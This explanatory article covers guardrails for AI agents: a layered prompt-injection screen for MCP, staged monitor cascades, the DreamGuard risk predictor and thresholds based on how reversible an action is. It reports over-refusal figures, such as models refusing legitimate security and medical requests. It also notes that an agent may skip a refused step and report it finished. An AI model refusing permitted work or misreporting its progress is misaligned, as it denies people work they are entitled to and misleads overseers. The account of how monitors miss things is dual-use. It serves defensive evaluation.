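Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. They first released the work in April 2026 and have since corrected it substantially. CASCADE screens text in systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. A rule module looks for suspicious patterns, and a second stage measures how similar the text is to 565 reference examples. A policy stage then combines the results and allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person.

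On 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them malicious, the later stages improved both error rates:

| | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The rule module's verdict | 83.53% | 52.66% |
| The pipeline's verdict | 94.77% | 11.70% |

Adding layers doesn't have to increase false alarms if a later stage can overrule an earlier one. Here, the later stages cleared 750 of the 801 harmless texts that the rules had flagged, and wrongly flagged 127 others.

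Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş warn that their experiment does not cleanly compare the same system with and without the later stages. They also tested a rule engine alone, which had a recall of 61.05% and a false-positive rate of 6.05%, but the audit showed that the pipeline contains a different rule engine. The table therefore uses the verdicts logged by the pipeline's own rule module, although nobody ran the pipeline with the later stages removed.

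A bigger problem is that the table counts every referral to a person as a flag. The pipeline referred 68.5% of the texts and blocked only 51 texts. If only blocks count, its recall is 0.80% and its false-positive rate is 1.51%. Most of the texts in the test were malicious, so the pipeline would refer a smaller share in an ordinary office. But at these rates it would send roughly one harmless text in nine to a person, which is far too many for a busy assistant.

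One layer of CASCADE, a guard that checks replies for words such as "password", raised mostly false alarms. The test contained no replies, so the software ran this guard on the first 100 characters of each input. It blocked 27 texts, 23 of them harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

The test texts also inflate CASCADE's results. About two thirds of them are wrapped in one of five fixed templates, and each template appears only with malicious texts or only with harmless ones. A rule that checks only the template would catch 72.84% of the malicious texts without a false alarm. On distinct texts without templates, CASCADE's recall was 85.84% and its false-positive rate was 21.13%. These figures are a better guide to its performance elsewhere.

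### A quick check first, a slow one after

Running a slow reviewer on every action is expensive, so many systems run a quick check on everything and use the slow reviewer only on what the quick check flags. As in the last row of the table of arrangements, the system then blocks an action only if both checks flag it, which reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Anthropic's auto mode shows this pattern. Its published error rates imply that the slower stage clears about 95% of the quick stage's false alarms on ordinary work, but also about 11% of its correct alarms about overeager actions. The slower stage can't catch anything that the quick one lets through, so the quick one leans towards blocking. According to Anthropic, both stages read the same text apart from the final instruction, so the server can reuse nearly all of its earlier computation.

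The average delay is roughly

quick check's time + (share flagged × slow check's time)

so the saving depends on how much the first check flags. CASCADE has an optional reviewer, a language model that takes about 2.5 seconds per text. It reviewed a third of the texts, which raised the average time from 0.01 to 0.83 seconds. If it had reviewed only 8.5%, the share of harmless actions that auto mode's quick stage flags, the average would have been a little over 0.2 seconds.

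CASCADE's reviewer turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, 1,443 of them correct, which cut the share of texts referred to a person from 68.5% to 38.6%. But it cleared no false alarms, because the policy stage did not act on any of its suggestions to allow a text. The reviewer classified 90 texts as harmless, of which 57 were harmless and 33 were attacks. Allowing all 90 would have removed 57 false alarms but let through 33 attacks, which is probably worse for an agent that can send money.

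### DreamGuard's running estimate of risk

A quick check can use a small predictive model instead of a language model that writes a verdict. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) presents one that takes about 25 milliseconds per call. It is meant for runs that gradually become harmful, such as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it.

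For each proposed tool call, DreamGuard works as follows:

1. A language model converts the request, the latest result and the proposed call into lists of numbers.
2. A small network updates its summary of the run so far and predicts what the summary would be after the call. The summary has a fixed size, so a longer run doesn't make the check slower.
3. From this prediction, one classifier estimates whether the call itself is harmful, and another estimates whether the run is heading towards harm.
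4. The software averages the second estimate in two ways, once over the run with more weight on recent steps and once over only the last few steps. It then combines the results.

With a as the weighted score for the call itself, and b and c as the two weighted averages, the usual form of the combination is

S = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

If a is 0.1, b is 0.4 and c is 0.5, then S is 0.73, so several moderate signs can add up to a strong one. DreamGuard blocks the call if the call's own score passes one threshold and puts it on hold if S passes another.

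To teach the second classifier to warn early, Lin and colleagues gave partial credit to the steps shortly before the first harmful one, with more credit for steps closer to it.

To account for repeated checks within a run, the thresholds are based on the highest score in each of a set of safe runs. For a target false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 safe runs, the threshold is the 96th-lowest of these scores, which only five of the runs reach. The 5% then applies to whole runs, however many calls they contain.

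This works only if later runs resemble the safe ones used for the calculation. DreamGuard wrongly flagged 3.7% of the safe runs in a held-out part of the dataset used to train it and set its thresholds. Every false-positive rate reported for this test is a multiple of 1/27, so the 3.7% may be one false alarm in 27 safe runs. With the same thresholds, it flagged 29.4% of the safe runs in AgentDojo. A company should therefore set the thresholds on its own agents' runs, as Lin and colleagues also suggest.

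The table compares DreamGuard with other guardrails on AgentDojo, including SafePred, which has a language model predict the consequences of each action. The last column estimates the delay over 30 calls by multiplying the delay per call by 30.

| Guardrail | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Seconds per call | Seconds per 30 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.45 | 13 |
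| AgentDoG 1.5 | 76.6% | 19.6% | 1.18 | 35 |
| GuardAgent | 57.8% | 30.6% | 7.03 | 211 |
| SafePred | 33.5% | 5.1% | 8.01 | 240 |
| DreamGuard | 76.9% | 29.4% | 0.03 | 1 |

The slow guardrails aren't more accurate here. DreamGuard is by far the fastest but raises nearly five times as many false alarms as Llama Guard 4, so on runs like these it would work better as a first check than as the final one. It did better in a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, with a safety rate of 72.92% while preserving 90.38% of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks.

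Other delays vary just as widely, from a few milliseconds for AgentSpec's coded conditions to 1.35 seconds for R2-Guard. Delay matters less for agents than for chatbots, because a user who has left an agent to work for an hour won't mind an extra 35 seconds, but someone waiting for a one-line answer will.

### Who bears the cost of refusals

An average false-positive rate can hide a high rate for a small group of people. If 2% of a company's requests come from its security team, and a check wrongly refuses 44% of those, the refusals add less than one percentage point to the company's overall rate.

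The 44% is realistic for some security work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them overall, 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack. These figures count evasive and overly generic answers as refusals.

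Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. People may mention authorisation mainly when a request sounds alarming, which would explain part of the gap. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from refused requests, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be due to chance, since a refused request may succeed on a second attempt anyway.

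When a model refuses a request, a person can rephrase it, but an agent responding to a break-in may skip the step and report that it has finished. Security staff still face this problem with newer models, though in a milder form. Anthropic warns that even for routine security work, users of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 "should expect high fallback rates", meaning an older model will often answer instead.

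In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (July 2026) found that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in a standard medical exam set and 99.4% of those in a test of diagnosing rare diseases. GPT-5 refused no questions in either set. Most of the refused exam questions concerned basic science that every medical student has to learn. None of the 1,945 refusals showed any sign of the promised fallback to an older model.

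Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't determine from outside what caused the refusals, but a filter is a plausible cause because many refusals contained no text. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model sooner. Anthropic updated the classifier in August, after these tests, but still doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research.

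Refusals on this scale are unusual in medicine. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 3 of 610 mental-health conversations and Claude Opus 5 refused 10, mostly about psychiatric medication or from clinicians asking about patient care. In *HealMed* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Google refused between 0% and 0.44% of medical questions. Refusals seem to be concentrated in particular topics and models, so a hospital would learn more from testing models on its own questions than from any published average.

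Over-refusal is also a problem when models control machines. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, more than other Claude models. Longer conversations may worsen this, since *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that needless refusals were especially common in complex, multi-turn exchanges.

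### Thresholds that depend on what can be undone

A single threshold for all of an agent's actions makes little sense, because the cost of a miss varies enormously while the cost of a false alarm hardly does. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, and C the cost of stopping a harmless action, then stopping is worthwhile when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

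p > C / (C + L)

Suppose stopping the office assistant to ask a question costs $1 of someone's time. The losses below are invented, but the company could estimate its own.

| Action | Loss if it is harmful | Stop if p exceeds | What this means in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a folder to the recycle bin | $10 | 9% | Quick check only |
| Email a colleague | $50 | 2% | Quick check, then a slower reviewer if it objects |
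| Email a file to an outside address | $1,000 | 0.1% | Slower reviewer every time, and a question if in doubt |
| Pay $4,000 to a new account | $4,000 | 0.025% | Always ask whoever approves payments |
| Permanently delete a folder | $100,000 | 0.001% | Look for another copy, then ask |

No guard model can reliably distinguish a probability of 0.025% from one of 0.1%, so the company should use a fixed rule that always requires a person to check the last two actions. Reading a document usually needs no separate check if a check on outgoing messages can stop the contents from leaving the company.

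The p in the formula is also a real probability, which a guard model's score usually isn't. In the example of a million requests, fewer than 5% of the flagged requests were harmful, whatever scores the model gave them. The company would need to compare the scores with outcomes in its own records before using them as p.

Anthropic's auto mode follows a rough version of the same idea. It skips reviewing edits that developers can easily reverse and concentrates on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic has dropped the trade-off for leaks of code or passwords. The reviewer is supposed to block them even when the user asks, so a user who wants to send the data has to do it personally or leave auto mode.

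A developer can also reduce the loss from a mistake instead of tuning the check. If the assistant's delete tool moves folders to a recycle bin for 30 days, most deletions belong in the first row of the table instead of the last. Holding emails to outside addresses for ten minutes, or payments to new accounts for a day, would give people time to cancel them. The assistant could then ask fewer questions, and users would be more likely to read the ones it still asks.
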